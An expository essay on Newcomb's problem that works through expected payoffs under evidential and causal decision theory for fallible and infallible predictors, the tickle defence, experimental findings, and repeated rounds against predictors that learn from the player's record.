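# Newcomb's Problem with Fallible Predictors and Repeated Rounds

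## Newcomb's problem, fallible prediction and repetition

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the forecast was one-boxing, or nothing if it was two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

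The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969, in an essay with the title "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In 1974 Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column for *Scientific American*, gave most of his space to Nozick, who had gone through more than 650 pages of readers' letters on the subject. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only the closed box and 37 favoured taking both. (Five readers proposed some form of cheating, and the other 17 objected to the set-up itself.)

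*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) specifies the order of events. The predictor examines the player, and perhaps the player's history, then makes a forecast and either fills the closed box or leaves it empty. The player then goes into another room to think, with ample time and complete freedom to overturn an earlier opinion. The thinking has to come last because, if the player did it while the predictor was still watching, it might influence the forecast, and the puzzle would lose its point.

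### Payoffs and accuracy

These are the standard payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (closed box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (closed box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The million swamps everything else in the arithmetic, so a smaller game is often easier to follow. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, use prizes of $1 and $10:

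| | Predictor expected one-boxing (closed box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (closed box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $10 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $11 | $1 |

Accuracy, written α, is the probability that the forecast is right. A single overall rate can mislead, so it is more useful to know how often the predictor is right about one-boxers and how often about two-boxers. Suppose that 95 players in 100 take both boxes, and that the predictor expects everyone to do so. It is right 95% of the time, yet the closed box is always empty, so a player's choice gives no evidence about what is inside. Neal, who finds this ambiguity between overall and separate accuracy already in a 1975 paper by Isaac Levi, assumes one accuracy that holds for each group separately, and α stands for that figure.

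Writers differ on how high the predictor's accuracy, α, should be. Nozick wanted a predictor who is almost certain to be right, and he supposed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do at 0.6, and notes that several later writers use 0.9. The size of the prizes also matters, because it determines the break-even accuracy, at which one-boxing and two-boxing have the same expected payoff.

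### Two ways to work out an expected payoff

The argument for one-boxing is that most people who take only the closed box find it full, while most people who take both boxes find the closed one empty. Decision theorists call the argument for two-boxing dominance. In each column of the tables, the lower row is better, by $1,000 in the standard game and by $1 in the small one, and the player's choice can no longer change which column applies.

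Each argument has a general theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act with the best expected outcome, given the news that you perform it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Write A for an act and S for a state of the closed box, full or empty. Then, adding up over the two states:

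EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × payoff(A, S)

CDT value of A = Σ P(S) × payoff(A, S)

The formulas differ only in the probability. P(S | A) is conditional: how likely the box is to be full, supposing that the player does A. P(S) is unconditional: how likely the player thinks a full box is, with no such supposition, and it is the same number for both acts. (The second formula is this simple because the act has no influence on the closed box. Where an act does influence a state, CDT counts the influence.)

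In the small game with α = 0.8, one-boxing is worth 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $0 = $8 under EDT, and two-boxing is worth 0.2 × $11 + 0.8 × $1 = $3. Di Lavore and colleagues get the same figures by writing the puzzle as a short program. The program draws a forecast and a choice at random, gives matching pairs four times the weight of mismatched ones, and then conditions on a choice by keeping only the cases where it was made.

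CDT values two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing, whether the player is undecided or sure of their choice. An undecided player might give a full box a probability of 0.5, which makes one-boxing worth $5 and two-boxing $6. If the player becomes sure that they will one-box, the probability rises to 0.8 and the values become $8 and $9. If they become sure that they will two-box, it falls to 0.2 and the values become $2 and $3.

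The $8 and $3 from the EDT calculation appear again in these pairs, so on both theories habitual one-boxers average $8 and habitual two-boxers average $3. The theories differ in which amounts they compare. EDT compares $8 with $3, while CDT compares $8 with $9, or $2 with $3, because the box's contents are the same for both acts.

This rests on the difference between a sign and a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. Philosophers have formulated CDT in several ways. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional sentence ("if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing"), while David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. These versions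 give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

Many of Gardner's correspondents objected that dominance applies only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act, and here they do. Relabeling the columns "forecast right" and "forecast wrong" makes their probabilities the same for both acts, but then neither act is better in both columns. In the small game, one-boxing pays $10 if the forecast is right and $0 if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1 if it is right and $11 if it is wrong.

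Nozick once held this position himself, and he argued against it with a story. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not have it. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing baseball would be good news about who his father was. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. He concluded that a correlation between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside, and that the act has to influence the state. He added that an easy case cannot settle a hard one without an explanation of why the hard one is less clear.

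### Policies, and what the predictor goes by

So far the player has chosen an act rather than a policy, which is a rule that gives the player's choice in every situation the game can produce. A single round with a closed box produces only one situation, so the policy is a single instruction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a game with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the player to one-box upon seeing it. A policy for that game needs one instruction for a full box and another for an empty one. When the game repeats, a policy may need an instruction for every possible history of play.

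A player with a randomised policy one-boxes with probability p instead of making a definite choice. Nozick discouraged such policies by stipulating that the predictor puts nothing in the closed box if it foresees that the player will leave the choice to chance. Neal finds this stipulation unmotivated. He suggests that one might as well leave the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms, and notes that people do randomise in ordinary games.

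Without the clause, a player's expected payoff in the small game is

$10 × P(closed box full) + $1 × P(player takes both)

whatever the predictor's method. The player takes the closed box either way, and the transparent box adds its dollar only on two-boxing. (In the standard game the two prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000.) The player controls the second term directly. Whether the first term moves with the player's behaviour depends on what the predictor goes by, and there are three possibilities to keep apart.

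- A record-based predictor judges from the player's choices in earlier rounds, for instance by always expecting a repeat of the last one.
- A policy-reading predictor knows the player's policy but not how any randomising within it will turn out, so a player who one-boxes with probability 0.8 gets a forecast of one-boxing, which is wrong one time in five.
- An act-tracking predictor makes forecasts that correlate with the choice actually made in that round, random choices included, as if someone had seen the dice land.

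A coin toss can distinguish an act-tracking predictor from the others. If the player tosses a fair coin at the final moment and acts on the result, a predictor that relies on the player's record or policy can be right only half the time, but an act-tracking predictor will still be right more often than that.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, tells a story of this last kind. His narrator has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as he could. Every time, a note in the closed box, signed "Professor Laplace", has correctly forecast his choice. Leslie supposes that the world is fully deterministic and that the professor has a computer model of the narrator that runs ahead of him. The model would also have to include his surroundings, since trivial stimuli could tip a choice that seems random. Leslie admits that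 nobody could build such a model in practice, because measuring the brain closely enough would probably destroy it and tiny errors would soon grow large.

Accuracy is ambiguous when the predictor reads policies, as an example of Neal's shows. Half of all players one-box with probability 0.8, the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart without error. If it forecasts each group's more likely act, it is right with probability 0.8 about both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a player who knows that their own probability of one-boxing is 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the closed box is full. For this player, the forecast is certain to be right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box, so the 0.8 figure applies to neither act.

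A player can sometimes infer the prediction from facts about themselves before choosing. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle, right 99% of the time, asks a philosophy student only whether she is a philosophy student. She knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can infer that the closed box is empty before she decides, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The 99% figure may be true of contestants in general, but it belongs in an EDT calculation only for a player who knows nothing else about themselves that bears on the prediction.

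Another family of theories focuses on policies. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws Newcomb's problem as a causal diagram in which the player's disposition, meaning their decision rule, influences the forecast. On this account, CDT treats the act as if it were unconnected to the disposition. Functional or updateless decision theory keeps the connection, so the player chooses as if settling the output of their decision rule everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. *Newcomb's Problem*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum (a research discussion site), words the principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm". Both the forecast and the act depend on that output, so a player who follows this principle one-boxes.

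Defenders of CDT can accept part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but irrational to one-box once the boxes are ready. The remaining dispute is whether an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to cultivate.

### Two meanings of "repeated"

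Neal excludes repetition by assuming that players have no motive to influence later predictions about them, which he says probably means that each person plays only once. Without that assumption, "repeated" can mean two quite different things.

Repetition may let choices influence later predictions. If the predictor relies on a record of past choices, today's choice is part of the evidence for tomorrow's prediction, so leaving $1 behind in this round may cause $10 to be in the box in the next. CDT counts this effect because it is ordinary causation, running forward in time. Ignoring it would repeat the mistake of a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, who decides not to study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His reasoning has the form of a dominance argument, but it fails because studying changes his chance of passing.

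"Repeated" may also mean only that the same situation recurs and the player sees the results. The predictor makes a fresh forecast each time, using a method that earlier choices do not affect. Leslie's narrator seems to be in this position: he has learned over twenty thousand rounds how good the professor is, but nothing in the story suggests that the professor has learned from those rounds. Both options include the closed box, so the player always finds out afterwards whether the forecast was right. But a player who has always taken both boxes has evidence only of how well the predictor forecasts two-boxing.

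The second meaning matters most for a learning agent, who starts out not knowing the probabilities, or perhaps even the rules, and adjusts their choices based on the results they have seen. CDT and EDT take P(S) or P(S | A) as given, but a learner must either estimate such probabilities from earlier rounds or choose based on the payoffs alone. A simple learner might track the average payoff of each act and favour the act with the higher average. Infra-Bayesian agents are more cautious learners that allow for uncertainty without assigning probabilities to it.

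## One round with a predictor that is sometimes wrong

### Where one-boxing starts to pay

Write M for the large prize, T for the small one and α for the predictor's accuracy. A one-boxer gets M if the forecast was right and nothing if it was wrong. A two-boxer always gets T, and gets M as well if the forecast was wrong. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), then:

value of one-boxing = α × M

value of two-boxing = (1 − α) × M + T

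These are equal when (2α − 1) × M = T, which gives the break-even accuracy:

α = 1/2 + T/(2M)

With the standard prizes this comes to 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip, and with the $1 and $10 prizes it comes to 0.55. EDT two-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is below the threshold and one-boxes when it is above.

Most discussions assume an accuracy far above the threshold. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses 0.9, at which one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Even at 0.6, where Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes, the EDT values are $600,000 and $401,000. These figures assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to the player however many they already have. Risk aversion raises the threshold only slightly in the standard game, to about 0.508 for a player who values money by its square root.

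Causal decision theory (CDT) values two-boxing at T more than one-boxing, however likely the player thinks a full box is. Accuracy can change that likelihood but not the difference, so CDT two-boxes at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.9 or 1. (One-boxers still leave richer on average whenever α is above break-even, as critics of CDT like to point out.)

### Two error rates

So far the predictor has been equally good with both kinds of player. Let a1 be the chance of a correct forecast for a one-boxer, and a2 the chance for a two-boxer. One-boxing is then worth a1 × M and two-boxing (1 − a2) × M + T, so EDT one-boxes when

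a1 + a2 − 1 > T/M

The left-hand side is the probability that the box is full given that the player one-boxes, minus the probability that it is full given that the player two-boxes. This difference, called the gap here, measures how strongly the player's choice indicates whether the box is full. When both accuracies equal α, the gap is 2α − 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier one.

A predictor's overall accuracy does not determine the gap. If 90% of players one-box and the predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone, it is right 90% of the time, but a1 is 1 and a2 is 0. The gap is zero, as it was for the predictor that always predicted two-boxing, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

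Conversely, EDT can recommend one-boxing even when the predictor is usually wrong. Suppose the predictor fills the box for 30% of one-boxers and 15% of two-boxers. In the same population, it is right only about a third of the time. But the gap between the two rates is 0.15, and in the small game EDT needs a gap of only 0.1 to recommend one-boxing.

| Predictor (small game, 90% of players one-box) | a1 | a2 | Overall accuracy | Gap | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
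|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good with both groups | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $8 | $3 |
| At break-even | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Always forecasts one-boxing | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | $10 | $11 |
| Stingy | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.355 | 0.15 | $3 | $2.50 |

### Is a perfect predictor a special case?

Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to take both boxes against a very good predictor but only one against an infallible predictor. He grants that this is intuitively attractive, but argues that it is the product of a well-documented cognitive illusion. By an infallible predictor he means one that is "certainly actually correct", so the player is certain that this forecast is in fact right.

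The arithmetic supports his view. In the standard game, raising α from 0.99 to 1 adds $20,000 to one-boxing's lead under EDT, and so does raising it from 0.60 to 0.61. Under CDT, two-boxing leads by $1,000 at every α. Someone who two-boxes at 0.99 and one-boxes at 1 therefore follows neither theory.

Ahmed's references include a 1953 paper by the economist Maurice Allais, which suggests that the illusion he has in mind is people's tendency to overvalue certainty. People will often give up more to turn a near-certainty into a certainty than to gain the same amount of probability elsewhere on the scale. If so, the charge of irrationality depends on a further premise, that expected utility is the right standard. Allais would have resisted that premise, since his paper attacked the axioms behind the standard. An ordinary dislike of risk does not justify switching at exactly 1. It raises the break-even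 point, as in the square-root example, but the value of one-boxing still rises smoothly towards that of a sure million and overtakes two-boxing somewhere short of certainty.

Perfection might also seem to matter because a forecast that is certain to be right rules out two of the four outcomes. The player can then reason without probabilities, since they will leave with either a million or a thousand and they prefer the million.

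This doesn't work as an argument against CDT because Ahmed's definition includes the word "actually". Suppose the box is full and the player takes only that box. If they had taken both, they would have had $1,001,000 and the forecast would have been wrong. Certainty that the forecast is right rules out this outcome actually happening, but it doesn't imply that the forecast would still have been right if the player had chosen differently. CDT compares what would happen under each act.

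A stronger kind of infallibility is conceivable. Leslie imagines a perfect double in the other half of the universe, who would throw a stone if the narrator did and "could not fail to". He calls this "quasi-causing", which is not true causation but which he thinks is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. This guarantee also covers the choices the narrator doesn't make, so mismatched outcomes are ruled out even hypothetically. One could reasonably think that such a connection between player and forecast changes the problem, but a predictor that has merely never been wrong need not have that connection. Ahmed's conclusion looks right for infallibility as he defines it, at least for anyone who accepts expected utility.

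### Weak predictors and the prisoner's dilemma

Predictors at the other end of the scale are only slightly better than chance, and these may be quite common. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are "one and the same problem". In a prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate cells must each decide whether to rat on the other. Each does better by ratting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both rat than if neither does.

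Lewis restates the choice in terms of money. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves their thousand. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem with the standard payoffs, where the other's choice takes the place of the forecast.

The other prisoner serves as a predictor because he resembles the player. One way to predict a player's choice would be to make a replica of the player and see what it does. Lewis says that replicas differ in quality and that even a poor one may have some significant predictive power. Another person in the same predicament is a replica of the poorer kind. In his view, the predictor need not be extremely reliable, as it is in the usual story, because the two conceptions of rationality still disagree when the player thinks the predictive process does little better than chance.

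The gap shows how little is needed. Suppose that the other prisoner is 50.1% likely to leave the thousand if this one leaves it, and 49.9% likely if this one takes it. The gap is 0.002. With these prizes EDT needs only 0.001, so it recommends leaving the money, while CDT recommends taking it. (Lewis was on the side of CDT, and explains that he calls the act "ratting" because he considers it rational.)

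The required accuracy is low here largely because the thousand is so small compared with the million. If the thousand were $500,000, the gap would have to exceed 0.5, which means an accuracy above 0.75, and few people would think the choice of a stranger in the next cell predicts their own that accurately. As T approaches M, the break-even accuracy approaches 1. Once T reaches M, two prisoners who rat do at least as well as two who don't, so there is no dilemma. Lewis's identification therefore gives every prisoner's dilemma of this form the structure of Newcomb's problem, but EDT and CDT recommend different choices only when the prisoners are similar enough for the stakes.

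The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has challenged Lewis's argument, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends it against him. In later work, Bermúdez distinguishes choosing against a fixed state of the world from choosing against another person who is also choosing. The distinction is real, but it does not seem enough to separate the puzzles, because two Newcomb problems placed side by side also make a game between two choosers. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses Lewis's model to recommend two-boxing in a single round but one-boxing under indefinite repetition.

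### What people choose

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, also treated the two puzzles together. Many of their subjects competed in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. This violates the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, a person who would choose the same act whatever the answer to a question should also choose it before knowing the answer.

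Shafir and Tversky tested Newcomb's problem with a fictitious computer program that predicted participants' choices from an existing database, so that nobody would suspect the predictor of seeing the future. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a more recent experimental paper, reports that 14 of the original study's 40 participants (35%) took both boxes and the other 65% took one. Shafir and Tversky attributed the majority's choice to "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act as if their choice could affect the box without believing that it can.

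A consistent follower of EDT could also show this pattern in both puzzles. Once the opponent's move is known, one's own move is no longer evidence about it, so EDT recommends competing. Before it is known, one's own move is evidence, and EDT recommends cooperating if the gap is large enough. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the participants were muddled about causes or were responding to evidence.

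*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two new studies, in which a game-show machine transferred $1,000,000 to a contestant's bank account if it predicted that the contestant would refuse an extra $1,000. In the first study, 84 of 99 participants refused the thousand (the equivalent of one-boxing). In the second, 61 of 92 took it. Three things had changed between the studies:

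- The story now explained that the machine collected its information about contestants before they arrived.
- Participants answered four comprehension questions instead of two, and the new questions drew attention to what happens when the machine is wrong.
- The researchers recruited through a different online platform.

They suspect that the comprehension questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the forecast came from and still found a majority of one-boxers. This is plausible, but it is hard to be sure because three things changed at once. In each study they also excluded about seven recruits in ten. The grounds included failing attention checks or comprehension questions, so the excluded recruits were mostly people one would want to know more about.

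The two-boxers were not obviously causal decision theorists either. Defenders of CDT such as James Joyce distinguish the best act from the act it would be best to learn one had done. A two-boxer of this kind should be pleased to discover that they had one-boxed, but in the second study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn that they had two-boxed.

Neither study varied the machine's accuracy. In the second study's scenario, the machine had made two million predictions without a mistake, so the results can't show whether people switch near the break-even point.

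### The tickle defence

EDT recommends one-boxing because of the gap. But the gap depends on what the player already knows, and some philosophers have argued that it disappears for a player with enough self-knowledge. If so, EDT would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does.

Huttegger introduces the idea with a literal tickle. Suppose a player feels a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the box is full. A player who has noticed whether the tickle is there learns nothing more about the box from their own choice, which is what it means for the tickle to "screen off" the box from the act.

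Real players have no such tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational player always has an equivalent "metatickle", a fact about their own beliefs and desires. He reasoned that some feature of the player must allow the predictor to forecast the choice. In a rational player, that feature can influence the choice only through beliefs and desires, because a rational player acts on those. He concluded that a player who knows their own beliefs and desires already knows everything the choice could reveal about the forecast.

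Suppose that in the small game, this self-knowledge makes the player 80% sure that the box is full. They are then 80% sure whichever act they consider, so EDT values one-boxing at $8 and two-boxing at $9, as CDT does.

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* developed EDT, focused on the end of deliberation. An act may be evidence about the box when the player starts thinking, but by the end the player's beliefs and desires already reflect that evidence. In *Decision*, a chapter written after that book, he also looked for a solution in how the player's probability judgments change.

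#### Skyrms's objection

Brian Skyrms asked whether a player who deliberates in this way would ever reach the end that Eells and Jeffrey describe. As Huttegger presents it, Skyrms's model tracks x, the player's current probability of two-boxing. It assumes that the player drifts towards whichever act currently has the higher EDT value. It also assumes that the gap between the two acts' EDT values shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, because a player who is nearly sure what they will do has little left to learn from doing it.

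To illustrate the problem, suppose the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 for an undecided player (x = 0.5) and zero for one who is certain (x = 0 or 1). In the small game, EDT favours one-boxing while the gap is above 0.1, which holds for x between about 0.03 and 0.97.

An undecided player starts at x = 0.5. One-boxing looks better, so x falls. When x drops below 0.03, the gap falls under 0.1, so two-boxing looks better and x rises again. The player settles at 0.03, nearly sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only a player who starts more than 97% sure of two-boxing ends up two-boxing.

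This counts against the reconciliation. At the resting point, both acts have the same EDT value, so EDT permits either, but CDT still forbids one-boxing.

Eells replied with a different model, in which the player feels some urgency to decide and so does not stay undecided for long. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of EDT, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also finds it unclear why urgency should push the player towards two boxes rather than one.

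#### Huttegger's reply

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption and replaces the second, which ties the gap to how sure the player is of their choice. The gap was supposed to close because the player learns about their own beliefs and desires, and a player can keep learning about these while still undecided. So Huttegger assumes that the gap shrinks for as long as deliberation continues, whatever the current value of x, and that once closed it stays closed.

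Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. In the small game, the player leans towards one-boxing at first. After three rounds the gap is 0.1 and the two acts look equally good, so Skyrms's player would stop there. Huttegger's player keeps thinking, because the choice is still correlated with the box and there may be more to find out. After the fourth round the gap is 0.05 and two-boxing looks better. From then on, x climbs towards 1. Huttegger shows that this happens from practically any starting point, under broad conditions on how the gap shrinks.

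He also argues that Skyrms's resting point is fragile. Even if the player does stop deliberating when the two acts seem equally good, the slightest further reduction in the gap makes two-boxing seem better and restarts deliberation.

The reply requires the gap to become small, but not zero, because EDT switches to two-boxing once the gap is below T/M. A larger prize in the closed box lowers this threshold, so the player needs more complete self-knowledge. The threshold is 0.1 in the small game and 0.001 in the standard game, where the halving player would need ten rounds instead of four.

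Lewis objected in 1981 that the defence works only for fully rational players who know their own minds. A partly rational player may be moved by something other than beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are, and decision theory ought to have advice for such a player too. Huttegger answers that every theory of rational choice idealises, including CDT, which asks players to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. If the aim is to compare the two theories at their best, it is fair to assume an ideal player for both.

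That seems a reasonable answer about idealisation, but Huttegger concedes that it leaves a harder case. A player may believe that the predictor knows more about how they make decisions than they could find out by introspection. This belief isn't obviously irrational, and for such a player the gap may stay open however long they think. Huttegger says they don't act with "integrity", because they believe that something besides their beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing what they do. He points out that CDT doesn't restore integrity, because a causal decision theorist in the same position two-boxes but still believes that hidden factors are helping to determine the choice.

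The strength of the tickle defence therefore depends on what information the predictor uses. The defence is strongest against a policy-reading predictor, because a player who knows their own policy knows everything the predictor used. It is weaker against an act-tracking predictor, because that predictor's forecasts tend to match even a last-minute coin toss, and the player can't tell how the coin will land by reflecting on their beliefs and desires.

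## Rounds predicted from the player's record

When the predictor bases each forecast on the player's earlier choices, the current choice helps cause the next forecast, so causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend one-boxing. Whether it does depends on how the predictor uses the record and how many rounds are left.

### A predictor that copies the last choice

The simplest record-based predictor always expects a repeat of the last choice. Suppose it reads that choice correctly with probability q. A player who one-boxes today will find a full box next round with probability q, and a player who two-boxes will find one with probability 1 − q. One-boxing therefore costs T now and adds (2q − 1) × M to what the player can expect next round. If a dollar next round is worth d dollars today, one-boxing is better when

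d × (2q − 1) × M > T

Later rounds don't affect the condition, because the box two rounds from now will depend on next round's choice. The condition is therefore the same in every round except the last, whatever has happened so far.

In the small game with q = 0.8, one-boxing gives up $1 this round for an expected $6 next round, so it is worthwhile if the discount d is above 1/6. The discount can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the choice between these readings makes little mathematical difference.

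Solving the condition for q gives

q > 1/2 + T/(2dM)

With no discounting (d = 1), this threshold equals the one-round break-even accuracy for evidential decision theory (EDT), which is 0.55 in the small game and 0.5005 in the standard one. The two are equal because both theories count the same expected extra money in favor of one-boxing. For EDT in one round, that money is in today's box, while for CDT here it is in tomorrow's. Discounting raises the threshold because the money comes later. At d = 0.5, the small game needs a q above 0.6.

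With q = 0.8, habitual one-boxers still average $8 a round and habitual two-boxers $3. A player who alternates averages $2 when one-boxing and $9 when two-boxing, or $5.50 overall, and the predictor is right about this player only 20% of the time. So q is how reliably the predictor reads the record, and it equals the accuracy α only for players who always make the same choice.

Dominance now favours one-boxing. This table adds the expected contents of the next box to today's payoff, with q = 0.8 and no discounting:

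| | Closed box full today | Closed box empty today |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $10 + $8 = $18 | $0 + $8 = $8 |
| Two-boxing | $11 + $2 = $13 | $1 + $2 = $3 |

One-boxing is $5 better in both columns. In the blog post *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, Schwarz calls a game a "monetary prisoner dilemma" if it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma when utility is measured by the money paid out. Likewise, two-boxing can look dominant in a table of today's money but not in a table of everything the player cares about.

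EDT recommends the same choices as CDT in this game. A player who remembers their last choice and knows how the predictor works already knows whether the chance of a full box is 80% or 20%, so today's choice is no further evidence about it. Neal would not call this a Newcomb problem, because he requires that nothing the player knows while deliberating should affect the probability that the forecast is right, given the act. Here, knowing the predictor's method and the player's record does affect that probability.

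Game theorists call the copying predictor's rule tit for tat. This strategy, which won Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. An imperfect version sometimes copies wrongly, as the predictor does when q is below 1. When two imperfect versions play each other, one error starts a long run of alternating defections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both average the same payoff as in random play.

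A player of the box game can avoid this by not retaliating. In the long run, someone who one-boxes after finding a full box and two-boxes after finding an empty one will average $5.50, while someone who keeps one-boxing despite the occasional undeserved empty box will average $8.

### The last round

A CDT agent two-boxes in the last round because there is no later forecast to influence. The effect on earlier rounds depends on whether the predictor anticipates this choice.

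Take a small game of three rounds with no discounting. The copying predictor, with q = 0.8, gives a newcomer a full box in round 1. These are the expected payoffs of four ways to play:

| Choices in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, one box, one box | $10 | $8 | $8 | $26 |
| One box, one box, both | $10 | $8 | $9 | $27 |
| One box, both, both | $10 | $9 | $3 | $22 |
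| Both, both, both | $11 | $3 | $3 | $17 |

The best play is to one-box twice and then take both boxes (none of the four sequences left out of the table earns more than $22). In a game of 3,000 rounds, the player would one-box 2,999 times and take both boxes in the last round. The copying predictor is mechanical, so it will fill the last box for a habitual one-boxer even when the player is obviously about to take both.

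Now replace it with a strategic predictor, who wants to be right and can work out what a rational player will do. In round 3 the player has nothing further to gain from a good record and will take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, whatever happened in rounds 1 and 2. But then the choice in round 2 can't affect the box in round 3, so the player takes both in round 2 as well, and the predictor foresees that too. The same reasoning applies to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. It leaves the player with $1 a round, or $3 in all, against $27 from the mechanical predictor. (The strategic predictor is right three times out of three. The mechanical one, facing the player's best sequence, is right only twice on average.)

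The argument works for any fixed number of rounds, but it needs strong assumptions. The player must be sure that the predictor is strategic, the predictor must be sure that the player is rational, and each must be sure of what the other is sure of. They must also stay sure after seeing moves that the argument rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this last point to Rabinowicz and others, and adds that even slight doubt about the opponent's rationality can make frequent cooperation rational.

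The doubt can be small. In the three-round game, suppose the player gives probability r to the predictor being mechanical. One-boxing in round 2 costs $1 and adds $6 × r to the expected contents of the last box, so it pays if r is above 1/6. The same calculation applies in round 1. A strategic predictor who knows of this doubt will expect one-boxing in the first two rounds and fill the box in each. In the standard game, a doubt of one in 600 is enough.

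People don't seem to follow backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long prisoner's dilemmas of known length much as they play those of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

Keeping the length of the game uncertain does not always stop the unravelling, because the induction can start from any round that both sides know to be beyond the end. The philosopher Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to notice this. His point appears to have the awkward consequence that a shopkeeper and a customer should cheat each other today, because they can be certain that they will make fewer than a trillion transactions.

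The usual model of indefinite repetition avoids this backward induction by assuming a constant chance of another round, which implies some chance that play continues after a thousand years. A chance that falls as the game goes on is more realistic, but the induction can then start from the round where future gains no longer justify a sacrifice in the present, provided that both sides can work out which round that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as implausible.

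None of this matters against a mechanical predictor. The player one-boxes as long as the chance of another round is high enough (above 1/6 in the small game with q = 0.8) and two-boxes once it is not.

### One problem or two?

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005), Christoph Schmidt-Petri uses results like these to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He starts from Lewis's argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and treats one-boxing as cooperation. Game theory then recommends two-boxing in a game played once and one-boxing in a game repeated indefinitely. He argues that Nozick's set-up is ambiguous between the two games and that each solution is right for one of them, so which solution looks plausible depends on which game the reader has in mind.

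Schmidt-Petri also explains the predictor's success by the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, whether they play once or many times, so an accurate forecast is unsurprising and doesn't require a supernatural predictor.

#### Does a track record make a repeated game?

Nozick's wording leaves room for the ambiguity. His player knows that the predictor has often been right about the player's own choices, and also about other people's choices in this very situation. But a track record alone doesn't give the player the reason to one-box that a repeated game can. That reason requires further rounds in which the predictions respond to what the player does now. A player can therefore have it at the start of a thousand rounds, before there is any record, but not in the last round, when the record is long. And if the predictor relies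 on something that past choices don't alter, CDT gives no reason to one-box even in an endless series.

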